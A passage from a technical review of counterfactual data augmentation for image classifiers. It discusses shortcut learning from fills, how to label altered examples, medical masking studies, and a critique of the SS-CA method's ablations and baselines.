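Tokens whose removal mattered were also harder to find in the retrained models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the best sets of tokens found by random search lowered ordinary models' confidence by 55.8 points on average, but retrained models' confidence by only 31.6. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. Training the models to give the same answers with most of the text missing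 may also have contributed.

### Learning the fill instead of unlearning the shortcut

Once altered examples enter the training data, the model can learn from the fill as well as from what remains. The simplest danger is that the fill goes with a particular label. Suppose a collection has 100 swans, 95 of them on water, and 100 geese, 95 of them on grass. A model can use the background as a shortcut, predicting "swan" for water and "goose" for grass. To balance the collection, someone adds 90 geese with generated water backgrounds and 90 swans with generated grass. Water now appears behind 95 swans and 95 geese, so whether the background is water or grass no longer predicts the bird. But a model that can also recognise generated backgrounds can keep the shortcut for real photographs and reverse it for generated backgrounds. This rule is right for 370 of the 380 pictures, or 97%, compared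 with 95% for the shortcut on the original collection.

*From Fake to Real* (2023) proves that if real and generated pictures differ at all, adding generated pictures to a biased real dataset always leaves some link between the label and the combination of spurious feature and picture type. Its remedy is to train first on balanced generated pictures alone, and then on the real ones.

In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tried to break the link between people's gender and the objects around them by using inpainting to put generated women and men into the same scenes. One training set kept the original person and added a generated person of the other gender, while another used generated people for both. The researchers covered the people in test pictures and compared how often the model guessed each gender. A ratio of 1 means no bias. For a ResNet-50,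 the ratio was 6.3 with the original data, 4.6 with the mixed set and 1.1 when all the people were generated. Accuracy at recognising objects hardly changed. Both new sets balance gender within each scene, so the difference between them probably comes from mixing real and generated people.

Networks can pick up such traces easily. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), classifiers learned to recognise inpainted pictures with over 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a trace that the inpainter had left across the whole picture, accuracy fell to between 57% and 60%, although the inpainted content remained.

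A model can also learn to behave differently when the fill is present, even if the fill appears equally often in every class. It might recognise a swan by its wings in images with grey patches, but still rely on the lake in images without them. The loss on altered examples would fall as intended, but the model would do no better on ordinary photographs.

This makes success on altered pictures hard to interpret. In *PRISM* (2025), a diffusion model erased medical devices from chest X-rays. The original classifier still classified the edited X-rays as containing devices, probably because devices often accompany fluid around the lungs in the data. After retraining with generated X-rays, it correctly classified the edited ones as device-free. It may have learned what the devices look like, or it may have learned to associate traces of the generator with "no device". Testing it on generated X-rays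 that still contain the device would help distinguish these explanations.

### Random regions as a control

The basic control is to apply the same fill to randomly chosen regions of the same size. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation* uses it for models that estimate the ejection fraction (EF), the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat:

u = |EF(region removed) − EF(original)| − |EF(control region removed) − EF(original)|

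If filling the heart chamber changes the estimate by 12 points and filling an equal area elsewhere changes it by 9, only 3 points are due to the loss of the chamber itself.

The control for training is a second model trained on examples with regions removed at random positions, keeping the number and sizes of the regions, the fill and the labelling rule the same. If it improves as much as the model trained on removal sets, the search has added nothing, and the gain comes from the fill or from hiding parts of the input in general. For text, Counterfactual Training already removes tokens at random.

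The position and outline of a removal set carry information about the class, which random regions don't reproduce. A stricter control would apply each picture's mask to a picture of another class, which keeps realistic shapes but breaks their link with the label. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, shows how much class information the masks contain. An evaluation should also test both models on unaltered photographs, because a model that uses the fill as a signal will improve only where the fill is present.

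## Which label should the altered example carry?

Two methods can hide the same part of a picture with the same fill and still train a model in opposite directions, because they label the result differently. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes CSS, a training method for models that answer questions about pictures. Both CSS and SS-CA, which is by a different Chen and colleagues, hide regions that contribute strongly to the correct answer. Given a photograph of a man in a green tie and a question about the tie's colour, CSS hides the tie and labels the altered example "not green", which trains the model to drop the answer "green" when the tie is missing. SS-CA hides regions that support "swan" but keeps the label "swan", so the model is trained to give the same answer without them.

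### The labels and their losses

In the table, *y* is the original label, p_y is the probability the model assigns to *y* on the altered example, and K is the number of classes.

| Label | Loss on the altered example | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| the original, *y* | −ln p_y | a core feature of *y* is still visible |
| "not *y*" | −ln(1 − p_y) | the picture no longer shows *y* |
| uniform (all classes equally likely) | −ln K − (1/K) · Σ ln p_c, summed over all classes c | nothing that remains should favour any class |
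| a target class, *t* | −ln p_t | the picture now shows core features of *t* |
| a teacher's output | mean squared difference between the two models' features | the teacher relies on core features |

The uniform loss is zero when every class has probability 1/K, and it grows as the model favours some classes over others. Chang and colleagues found that the uniform target worked poorly on their images. They also tried spreading the probability evenly over all classes except *y*, but settled on the loss −ln(1 − p_y).

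Removing features does not by itself turn an example into a member of a target class. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a method that does, by replacing the distinctive parts of the original class with features of the target class. If features are only removed, using the rival class from the search as the label would train the model to repeat its mistake.

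Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* that the original label is unsuitable for masked images because masking may distort their content. They instead train their model to match the features of a second, pre-trained model, called a teacher.

With more than two classes, the label "not *y*" doesn't specify what the picture shows. Suppose someone hides the whole swan, and the lake alone still produces the logits from the earlier example, 5 for swan, 3 for goose and 1 for pelican. The "not swan" loss pushes the swan logit down with a strength of 0.87 and pushes the other two up in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.76 for goose and 0.10 for pelican. The model could end up classifying every empty lake as a goose while this loss stayed close to zero. The uniform target pushes the swan logit down by 0.53 and raises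 goose by 0.22 and pelican by 0.32, which moves all three towards equality.

With two classes, "not diseased" can only mean "healthy", so the "not" loss is the same as the loss for the opposite class.

### What the removal set contained

If the removal set contains only spurious features, the original label is correct, and any other hand-made label would train the model to ignore the core features.

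The original label is also correct if the set contained one of several core features and the rest are easy to see. It becomes doubtful as less of the object remains. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) offers a compromise for cropped pictures by lowering the confidence of the label as the visible share of the picture shrinks. The drop follows a curve because people still recognise objects well under mild to moderate occlusion, and their accuracy then falls towards chance. One curve of this shape is

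confidence = 1 − (1 − 1/K) · (1 − v)²,

where v is the visible share. With ten classes, a half-visible picture gets a label with 78% confidence, and a picture with only a tenth visible gets 27%. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) extends the idea to other changes, such as noise and rotation, but finds, as its title states, that combining augmentations reduces the benefit.

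Soft Augmentation assumes that one curve fits all pictures and that all information is lost only when nothing is visible. Neither assumption suits a removal set, which covers the most informative regions by design. For example, the only sign of disease in a medical scan may be a lesion that fills 1% of the picture. Hiding the lesion leaves 99% of the scan visible, so with two classes the curve above would still assign 99.995% confidence to "diseased".

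That scan is the clearest case of a removal set that contains the only core feature. If the altered scan keeps the label "diseased", nothing visible in it supports the label. Training can then lower the loss only by teaching the model to diagnose from whatever else correlates with the disease, such as the look of a particular scanner, a hospital's tag in the corner or the fill itself.

The right label depends on the fill. If a black box covers the lesion, a doctor cannot tell whether there is disease underneath, so the uniform target is appropriate when the two classes are equally common. If an inpainting model replaces the lesion with convincing healthy tissue, the picture shows a healthy patient, and "not diseased" is correct. The same fill should then also appear on scans that were healthy to begin with, so that it is not associated with only one label.

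### A model with two cues

A small logistic model shows how each label changes the weights. It predicts disease with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w_c·c + w_b·b.

The core cue c is +1 for a lesion and −1 for healthy tissue. The background cue b is +1 for the tag of a hospital that treats mostly diseased patients and −1 for another hospital's tag. Removing either cue sets it to 0. Suppose w_c = 1 and w_b = 2, so the model relies more on the tag than on the lesion.

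A diseased scan from the first hospital has z = 3 and p = 0.953. Hiding the lesion sets c to 0, which gives z = 2 and p = 0.881. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_b is (p − target) · b, and training moves the weight in the opposite direction.

| Label of the altered scan | Target for p | Gradient on w_b | Effect on w_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "diseased" (kept) | 1 | −0.119 | rises |
| "not diseased" | 0 | +0.881 | falls |
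| uniform | 0.5 | +0.381 | falls |

The kept label makes the model rely more on the tag, while the other two labels reduce that reliance. None of the three changes w_c directly, because its gradient is multiplied by c, which is 0 in the altered example. The benefit to the lesion cue comes from the original scans. While w_b is 2, an original scan with both cues has a gradient of only −0.047 on w_c, because the model already predicts the correct label with high confidence. If w_b drops to 0, p on the same scan falls to 0.731 and the gradient becomes −0.269, so ordinary training strengthens the lesion cue almost six times as fast.

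The uniform target and "not diseased" both lower w_b at first, but only the uniform target stops at zero. Its gradient is p − 0.5, which shrinks as w_b falls and reaches zero when w_b does. If w_b were negative, the gradient would push it back up. The "not" loss has a gradient of p, which is always positive and is still 0.5 when w_b reaches zero. This loss taken alone therefore pushes w_b below zero, and the model would then treat the first hospital's tag as evidence of health.

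The size of the tag's weight, w_b, depends on how well the tag predicts the disease. Suppose the tag matches the true label in 95% of scans, both classes are equally common, and the model learns w_b from lesion-hidden versions of all the scans. With the kept label, the model learns to predict p = 0.95 for the first hospital's tag, so w_b = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The uniform target brings w_b to 0. The "not" loss brings it to −2.94, so the model learns the same correlation as with the kept label, but in reverse. Training on the original scans at the same time raises a negative w_b, although this effect fades as the lesion cue becomes strong enough to classify those scans without the tag.

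The calculation also shows why the training data alone cannot justify the uniform target. In this collection, the best estimate of the chance of disease is 95% for a scan with the first hospital's tag and a hidden lesion. A 50% target deliberately discards that information. This makes sense only if someone has decided that the tag should not count, for example because the model will be used at hospitals where the tag is not linked to disease in the same way.

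Now suppose someone hides the tag and leaves the lesion visible. Then z = 1 and p = 0.731, and the gradients on w_c are −0.269 for the kept label, +0.731 for "not diseased" and +0.231 for the uniform target. Training on the kept label now strengthens the lesion cue, as it should, and training on either of the other two weakens it. Whenever the remaining cue agrees with the original label, the kept label strengthens that cue and "not *y*" weakens it. The uniform target also weakens it if the model still leans towards *y*.

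Keeping the label can strengthen a spurious cue even when the label is still true. Suppose the scan has a second core cue, such as swelling around the lesion, and someone hides only the lesion. The gradients on the swelling's weight and the tag's weight are both p − 1, so the altered example strengthens both cues equally. Likewise, a model trained to recognise a swan without its neck may learn to use the wings, the lake or both. The minority of examples in which the background suggests the wrong label favour the wings over the lake. If the training data contain no such examples, the kept label gives no reason to prefer either.

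### Hidden organs in medical images

Medical experiments show how much a network can learn from pictures without their core features. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out the lungs in chest X-rays, kept the labels, and trained networks on the altered images. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with a condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

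Networks trained and tested with the same kind of masking detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93, even when rectangular boxes hid the lungs and much of their surroundings. For pneumonia, networks trained with these boxes reached at least 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using more information from the images than these basic facts.

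Some of what they found may be legitimate. Sourget and colleagues point out that fluid collects in the space around the lungs and can remain visible when a mask follows the lungs' outline. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs themselves, so the pneumonia result points more clearly to spurious cues.

The result was different for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. When Sourget and colleagues hid the disc in both training and test photographs, AUC was 0.58 with a mask that followed the disc's outline and 0.44 with a box, compared with 0.68 for full photographs. Under the two-cue model, a possible reason is that the background hardly predicts the label, so the network can learn little from it when the label is kept. But the collection had only 1,345 photographs, and Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier study of eye photographs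 that found good results without the disc. Whether keeping the label does harm therefore depends on the collection as well as on the removed region.

The opposite procedure hides everything outside the lungs and keeps the label, which would be correct if the mask removed only spurious features. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) tested this with automatically drawn lung masks. A ResNet-50 trained on the full images had the best average AUC, 0.794. Tight masks lowered the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, for both networks tested. Masks with a wider margin recovered part of the loss. The study attributes the drop to information lost at the edges, but the loss of shortcuts could also explain part of it.

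Large masks can easily hide a whole lesion by accident. *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging* (2026) examined the masks used in self-supervised training, in which a model learns from unlabeled scans by predicting hidden parts from visible ones. These masks completely hid the lesion in about 75% of cases for the kidney and liver and 70% for the pancreas. This cannot teach the model a false diagnosis, because the training uses no labels. But the same masks would be a poor choice for training a classifier if the altered scans kept their original labels, because most altered scans of diseased patients would show no lesion.

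### Can a method choose the label itself?

A training set may need millions of altered examples, so it would help if the method could work out what each removal set contained. CSS tries to do this using the model's own answers. It scores each object in the picture by its gradient-based contribution to the correct answer, then selects the smallest group that accounts for more than 65% of the total after a softmax. It shows the model only these objects, together with the question. If a correct answer is among the model's top answers, CSS deletes it from the label of the picture in which these objects are hidden. Any other correct answer stays in that label.

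When the model can find every correct answer from the selected objects alone, the altered example has a target of zero for every possible answer. This requires a model that scores each answer separately, since softmax probabilities must sum to 1. CSS reached 58.95% accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, a gain of 6.5 points. VQA-CP gives questions different typical answers in training and testing, so a model can't do well by guessing the most common training answer. A later version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), assigns soft answers instead of only keeping or deleting answers.

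The rule assumes that if the removed objects are sufficient for the answer, the rest of the picture is not. This is reasonable for the colour of a man's only tie. It fails for a swan whose head and neck are each sufficient, because the picture without the head still shows a swan. It would fail worse if the model recognised swans from the lake. The lake alone would then produce "swan", so the rule would label a picture with the lake removed "not swan" even though the swan was fully visible. CSS reduces this risk by considering only objects whose names are close in meaning to nouns in the question or answer, a check that doesn't depend on what the model uses.

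SS-CA's search removes regions until the prediction changes or it reaches a step limit, but the final fill is milder. Chen and colleagues keep the altered picture only if the fill reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class and the model still predicts the correct class. They treat the correct prediction as a sign that the picture has kept its meaning.

The two-cue model passes this test by relying on the tag. If someone hides the lesion, z falls from 3 to 2, so the lead shrinks, but the model still predicts "diseased". SS-CA's filter would accept this scan and keep its label, which strengthens the model's reliance on the tag. It would also accept the scan with the tag hidden and the lesion visible, where z falls from 3 to 1. The filter checks whether the model still predicts the label, and a model with a shortcut can do that without any core feature.

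Using a model's full output as the label has the same weakness if that model shares the shortcut. *See or Guess* (2024), for example, trains a captioning model on masked pictures with captions that its initial version generated for them.

Better attribution would not solve the problem. Even a perfectly faithful attribution shows only what the model uses, while whether a cue is "core" or "spurious" depends on what makes the label true. In the two-cue model, such an attribution gives the tag twice the weight of the lesion. It would do the same if the tag were the true sign of disease and the lesion an artifact of data collection, because swapping the cues' names doesn't change the formula, the gradients or the predictions.

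Attributions are also unreliable for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some models to depend on an artificial signal, such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed the dependence by showing that adding the signal to other pictures moved more than 85% of them to the associated class. Attribution maps revealed visible signals to testers who knew what to look for, but were less effective for blur. When testers had only pictures without the signal, the maps could not reliably separate these models from normal ones. The maps also sometimes pointed to the signal in models that did not depend on it.

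Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models using explanations. None of the methods tested helped participants detect the problem unless someone had told them about possible spurious signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares models with and without the spurious correlation and concludes that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals after all. But someone who wants to correct a single model usually has no clean version to compare it with, and even a successful comparison would show only that the two models use different features. Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding which features are spurious ultimately requires "domain expertise".

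Once people or a segmentation model have outlined the core features, a program can apply that expertise automatically by comparing the outline with each removal set. It keeps the label when enough of the outlined area remains visible. When the set covers the whole area, it uses "not *y*" or the uniform target, depending on the fill. Outlines of whole objects are easier to get than outlines of every core feature, so the hard part is deciding how much of the object must remain visible.

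Data from several sources can provide similar information without outlines. If a tag is associated with disease at one hospital but not at another, while the lesion is associated with disease at both, the tag is probably spurious. Xiao and colleagues mention a possible solution, which is to look for features that stay the same when the distribution shifts, but they had no data from shifted distributions. Comparing sources also misses any shortcut that all of them share, such as a ruler that doctors everywhere place beside suspicious lesions.

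## Does hiding the regions a model relies on make it more robust?

SS-CA is the main recent test of whether a model becomes more robust when training hides the regions it relies on, and its two versions report very different gains. Hiding parts of training images is an older practice, and an early experiment suggested that hiding random parts works as well as hiding carefully chosen ones.

### Random and targeted erasing

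Several methods from 2017 hide part of each training image and keep its label. Cutout blanks a square at a random position. Random Erasing uses rectangles of varying size and can fill them with random values, while Hide-and-Seek divides the image into a grid and hides a random selection of cells. Adversarial erasing instead removes the region that a trained network relies on most, then trains again on the rest to find the next most useful region. Its purpose was to locate whole objects using only class labels, not to build a better classifier.

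Cutout began as a targeted method too. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) recorded where each picture activated the network most strongly, then blanked the positions with above-average activation on the next pass through the data. This often hid heads, legs or wheels. It worked well, but blanking random squares of a fixed size worked just as well, so they dropped the targeting.

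Hiding random squares of the image with Cutout reduced the error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 4.72% to 3.99%. The spread over five runs was 0.21 points without Cutout and 0.13 with it, so the gain is clear. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, error fell from 22.46% to 21.96% with spreads of 0.31 and 0.24, so the gain is less convincing.

The size of the square mattered more than its shape. The best square was half the picture's width on CIFAR-10 and a quarter on CIFAR-100, and larger ones eventually made the network worse than it was without Cutout. Letting squares extend past the edge of the picture was also critical, and on CIFAR-10 this reduces the average hidden area from 25% to about 19%. DeVries and Taylor suggest that the network needs some examples with most of the picture visible. Leaving half the pictures unaltered gave similar results.

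These experiments measured in-distribution accuracy, so targeting could still help on other kinds of pictures. Xiao and colleagues note that a network trained to reconstruct pictures can produce a plausible whole from a random quarter of the patches. Random masking may therefore leave most of the information in place, including spurious correlations that targeted masking could remove.

### How SS-CA chooses the regions

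In the 2026 revision of SS-CA, Chen and colleagues start by having the model classify the picture, then pick a rival class at random from the highest-scoring wrong ones. The swan's rival might be "goose" one time and "pelican" another, so the same picture can produce different removal sets.

The search then looks for regions whose removal favours the rival. Let p_y(X) and p_r(X) be the model's confidence in the correct class and in the rival when only the regions in X are visible, and let U be the set of all regions. A candidate set S gets two scores:

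deletion(S) = λ₁ · p_r(U∖S) + λ₂ · (1 − p_y(U∖S))

insertion(S) = λ₁ · (1 − p_r(S)) + λ₂ · p_y(S)

The deletion score is high if the picture without S looks like the rival and not like the correct class. The insertion score is high if S alone looks like the correct class and not like the rival. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the rival and the correct class.

In the earlier swan example, the model gave the full picture a probability of 87% for "swan" and 12% for "goose". With both weights at 1, the deletion score for the full picture is 0.12 + 0.13 = 0.25. Blanking the neck and two patches of water changed the probabilities to 17% and 77%, which raises the deletion score to 0.77 + 0.83 = 1.60. If the model gave 74% for "swan" and 16% for "goose" when shown only those three regions, the insertion score would be 0.84 + 0.74 = 1.58. The total would then be about 3.2 out of a possible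 4.

Greedy search builds S by repeatedly adding the region that raises the total most. It stops when the prediction changes or after a fixed number of steps. Chen and colleagues say the goal is to find the minimal set that flips the prediction, but a search that only adds regions does not guarantee a minimal set. The search also sets removed pixels to zero, so the prediction may change partly because of the blank areas.

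The two scores together have a familiar form. If G(X) = λ₂ · p_y(X) − λ₁ · p_r(X), the total equals

G(S) − G(U∖S) + λ₁ + λ₂.

This objective differs only by a constant from the symmetric one that Gu and colleagues analysed, so the standard guarantee for greedy search does not apply. The November 2025 version nevertheless credits its success to a "submodular optimization objective".

### From the removal set to the training example

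The two versions of SS-CA differ in what they do with the regions they find.

| | November 2025 | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | background patches from other pictures | a mix of low-frequency content, blur and average values |
| Keeps an altered example if | the rival class gains enough confidence | the correct class's lead shrinks but the prediction stays the same |
| Label | original | original |

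The donor patches in the November version come from backgrounds that Chen and colleagues took from "ImageNet and its variants". They used backgrounds to avoid black or noisy areas, which a model could learn as a new shortcut. The wording does not specify whether the variants include ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. If they do, the training pictures contain material from the test sets.

The revision fills the region with its own low-frequency content, which is what remains after filtering out fine detail. This avoids bringing in content from other pictures, but it keeps the region's rough shapes and colours, so it weakens the evidence there more than it removes it.

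The revision changes what "counterfactual" means. In the November version, the term fits the altered example reasonably well, because the model has become more confident in a rival class and, with a high enough threshold, predicts it instead of the correct one. In the revision, the prediction changes only during the search, when the regions are blank. The example added to the training data has the same label and prediction as the original. "Counterfactual" therefore describes how the method chose the regions, and the training example resembles a partly blurred picture from ordinary augmentation.

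The revision's examples usually give a weaker training signal. Suppose its fill changes the logits for swan, goose and pelican from 5, 3 and 1 to 3.8, 3.4 and 1. The model still predicts "swan", with a probability of 58% and a loss of 0.55, compared with a loss of 0.14 for the original picture and 1.77 for the version that flipped to "goose". But with the revision, the model is less likely to train on a picture that no longer shows a swan.

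The revision's filter can also exclude the pictures that SS-CA should help most. If a model recognises a swan only by its neck, a fill that hides the neck well will change the prediction, so the filter will keep the picture only if enough of the neck remains for the model to recognise.

Both versions train on original and altered pictures together. The November version averages the loss separately over the originals in a batch and over the altered examples that pass the filter, then adds the two averages. The fewer altered examples pass, the more each one counts. With 128 originals and four altered examples, each altered example, including any with a wrong label, counts 32 times as much as an original.

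### Results of the two versions

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested a vision transformer (ViT), a ResNet-101 and CLIP on the full ImageNet (ImageNet-1k), a 100-class subset (ImageNet-100), and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and small pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent with conventional training and with SS-CA.

| Training set and model | In-distribution | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
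|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, CLIP | 89.50 → 91.14 | 60.94 → 62.59 | 57.56 → 59.07 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT | 93.45 → 93.82 | 53.15 → 54.94 | 47.81 → 49.71 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-101 | 91.33 → 91.95 | 50.13 → 51.22 | 45.76 → 46.45 |
| TinyImageNet, CLIP | 73.31 → 74.42 | 46.43 → 46.87 | 54.99 → 55.77 |
| TinyImageNet, ViT | 86.68 → 87.20 | 24.40 → 25.99 | 30.90 → 31.56 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-101 | 75.67 → 75.94 | 11.29 → 13.66 | 11.34 → 12.15 |
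| ImageNet-1k, CLIP | 71.44 → 72.07 | 31.63 → 31.89 | 33.94 → 34.35 |

SS-CA did better in all 21 comparisons, and in every case it also beat both Xiao and colleagues' method and an earlier one based on Grad-CAM. But the gains are modest, between 0.26 and 2.37 points. The smallest is on ImageNet-R after training on ImageNet-1k, and the largest is for a ResNet-101 that still misclassifies 86% of ImageNet-R.

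The revision reports much larger gains for some of the same combinations.

| Model and test | Gain in November 2025 | Gain in the 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on ImageNet-1k, in-distribution | 0.63 | 5.70 |
| CLIP trained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-R | 0.26 | 18.04 |
| ResNet-101 trained on TinyImageNet, ImageNet-R | 2.37 | 9.52 |
| ResNet-101 trained on TinyImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.81 | 11.33 |

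For CLIP on ImageNet-1k, this gives an accuracy of 77.14% in-distribution and 49.67% on ImageNet-R. It does not always help, though. The in-distribution accuracy of a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-1k fell slightly, from 79.01% to 78.93%.

Chen and colleagues say the method steers models away from spurious correlations, but the November tests did not include ImageNet-9 or Waterbirds, which directly test whether a model relies on the background as a shortcut.

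Chen and colleagues also tested CLIP on altered versions of the ImageNet-100 test pictures. The November results show why it is worth checking both a model's accuracy on altered pictures and how far that falls below its accuracy on unaltered ones.

| Test pictures | Conventional training | SS-CA | Drop, conventional | Drop, SS-CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.50 | 91.14 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 72.76 | 75.66 | 16.74 | 15.48 |
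| Gaussian blur | 87.90 | 88.84 | 1.60 | 2.30 |
| Changed brightness | 83.86 | 85.68 | 5.64 | 5.46 |
| Changed contrast | 84.80 | 86.48 | 4.70 | 4.66 |
| Upside down | 69.60 | 72.30 | 19.90 | 18.84 |

SS-CA is more accurate than the conventional model under every alteration, but it was already 1.64 points ahead on the unaltered pictures. Noise and turning the picture upside down reduce its accuracy by about one point less than they reduce the conventional model's. Brightness and contrast affect both models about equally, and blur hurts SS-CA slightly more. The revision reports a gain of about four points under Gaussian noise, compared with 2.90 in the November version.

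### How much comes from choosing the regions?

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. In the revision's ablation for CLIP on ImageNet-1k, region selection without the new fill raised in-distribution accuracy from 71.44% to 72.35% and ImageNet-R accuracy from 31.63% to 34.77%. These increases are about a sixth of the full method's gain on each test, and the rest of the gain appeared when the new fill was added.

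A possible explanation is that the fill trains the model to depend less on texture. Filling a region with blur or low-frequency content removes its fine detail, and texture is a poor guide in sketches and in much of ImageNet-R. Training on partly blurred photographs might therefore improve accuracy on these tests wherever the blur is placed. If so, the revision's results do not depend much on hiding the regions the model relies on.

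The November ablation, for CLIP on ImageNet-100, suggests the opposite.

| Altered examples | In-distribution | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.50 | 60.94 | 57.56 |
| Regions from Grad-CAM | 90.04 | 61.21 | 57.98 |
| Regions from LIMA | 90.41 | 61.55 | 58.32 |
| Regions from Counterfactual Grad-CAM | 89.14 | 60.90 | 56.89 |
| Regions from SS-CA's search | 91.14 | 62.59 | 59.07 |
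| SS-CA's search with additional backgrounds | 91.28 | 62.68 | 59.14 |

Here the choice of regions accounts for nearly all the gain, and the additional backgrounds add at most 0.14 points. That figure is uncertain because the November version gives 91.18% in its text but 91.28% in its table. The main results match the row without additional backgrounds, although Chen and colleagues describe the background fill as part of the full method.

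The two ablations support different explanations of why SS-CA works, but they don't directly contradict each other because they used different training sets and fills.

Counterfactual Grad-CAM, which adds a rival class to the heat-map method, scores below the baseline on all three tests, by 0.36 points in-distribution, 0.04 on ImageNet-R and 0.67 on ImageNet-Sketch. Chen and colleagues conclude that a poorly designed counterfactual objective can mislead a model. This is plausible, since the heat map is made without testing whether removing a region has the intended effect. But the gaps are small, and without knowing how much results vary between runs, it is hard to say whether the method did harm or just failed to help.

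### Are the baselines sound?

The November version says its scores are averages over several runs, but neither version reports how much the runs varied. One baseline gives a rough idea of how large that variation might be.

In Xiao and colleagues' method, the teacher whose features the model must match is its own original encoder. (The encoder is the part of the model that turns a picture into features.) The loss is

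L = CE(g(f(x)), y) + β · MSE(f₀(x′), f(x′)),

where CE is the cross-entropy, MSE is the mean squared difference, g is the final classification layer, f is the encoder in training, f₀ is the original encoder, and x′ is the masked picture. In the November experiments with CLIP, however, Chen and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a final linear layer. In that case f and f₀ are identical, so the second term is always zero and the method reduces to conventional training.

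The reported scores still differ. After training on TinyImageNet, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R was 46.43% with conventional training and 45.86% with Xiao and colleagues' method. On upside-down ImageNet-100 pictures, the figures were 69.60% and 70.27%. If Chen and colleagues used the loss as published, these differences of 0.57 and 0.67 points can only come from chance or training details. If they adapted it, for example by comparing outputs after the trainable layer, their baseline was not quite the published method.

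In the TinyImageNet comparison, SS-CA gained 0.44 points on ImageNet-R, less than the gap between the two baselines. The ImageNet-100 gains for CLIP, at around 1.6 points, are clearly larger than the gaps between the baselines there. On ImageNet-1k the baselines differ by no more than 0.10 points, so the November gains of 0.26 to 0.63 points may be real even though they are small.

The revision's gain of 18 points is far too large to come from this kind of variation, but part of it may only recover robustness that CLIP had before fine-tuning. CLIP can classify pictures without any training on ImageNet by comparing them with written class names (zero-shot classification). Xiao and colleagues credit large pre-trained models such as CLIP with exceptional robustness and warn that fine-tuning can reduce it dramatically. The baseline's 31.63% accuracy on ImageNet-R may therefore be low because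 CLIP lost robustness when it was fine-tuned on the ImageNet classes.

The natural check is to add CLIP's zero-shot accuracy to the comparison, using the same answer options for every method. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a model that chooses among all 1,000 will make more mistakes. With a frozen encoder, the features do not change, so any loss of robustness must come from the final layer. This also means SS-CA could not improve how well the frozen CLIP detects a swan's wings. It could only change how much weight the final layer gives to features that CLIP already computes.

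The baseline figures for CLIP on ImageNet-1k are identical to two decimal places in both versions, which suggests that Chen and colleagues reused them instead of retraining the baselines. The comparison remains fair only if the revised SS-CA used the same training settings.

### The missing random control

Neither version includes a model trained with the same fill applied to randomly chosen regions. This is the most important gap in the evidence for SS-CA, because DeVries and Taylor found that random squares worked as well as targeted ones, and most of the revision's gain came with the fill. Even in the November ablation, regions from plain Grad-CAM produced a third of the in-distribution gain, although Chen and colleagues consider such maps only weakly faithful.

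A control for SS-CA would need to hide random regions of the same size with the same fill. Random regions often contain nothing important, so fewer of them would reduce the correct class's lead enough to pass the filter. Comparing a control that uses the filter with one that skips it, with the same number of altered examples in each, could show how much the filter contributes.

The control would also show whether the search is worth the extra training time. The revision reports that SS-CA takes 1.54 times as long as conventional training, while Cutout adds almost no time because the computer can blank the squares while it loads the data. The time reported for SS-CA is low for a greedy search. With 49 regions, choosing five means testing 235 candidate sets. Testing each set S takes one pass through the network for S alone and another for the rest of the picture, or 470 passes in total. An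 ordinary training step takes about as long as three passes per picture, so an extra 54% would allow one such search per 290 pictures. This suggests that SS-CA searches only a small share of pictures or uses a much faster search.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, report better-controlled experiments on a related method, which penalises the model's attributions instead of adding altered examples. Several of them also worked on SS-CA, so this is not independent evidence. The method uses LIMA's search to rank up to ten of a picture's 50 regions, then compares them with a human-made outline of the object. If the top region lies outside the outline, an extra loss reduces its influence on the prediction. Another loss limits what lower-ranked regions outside the outline can add.

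Two control methods used the same outlines without any attribution. One sometimes replaced the background with the average colour, and the other pasted the object onto a background from another picture. The test sets were Saliency-Bench, which contains everyday scenes, and a set of 919 ImageNet categories with outlined objects (also called ImageNet-S, but unrelated to ImageNet-Sketch). The table gives in-distribution accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

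| Test set and model | Plain fine-tuning | Background removed | Background swapped | Attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.61 | 64.35 | 64.78 | 65.43 |
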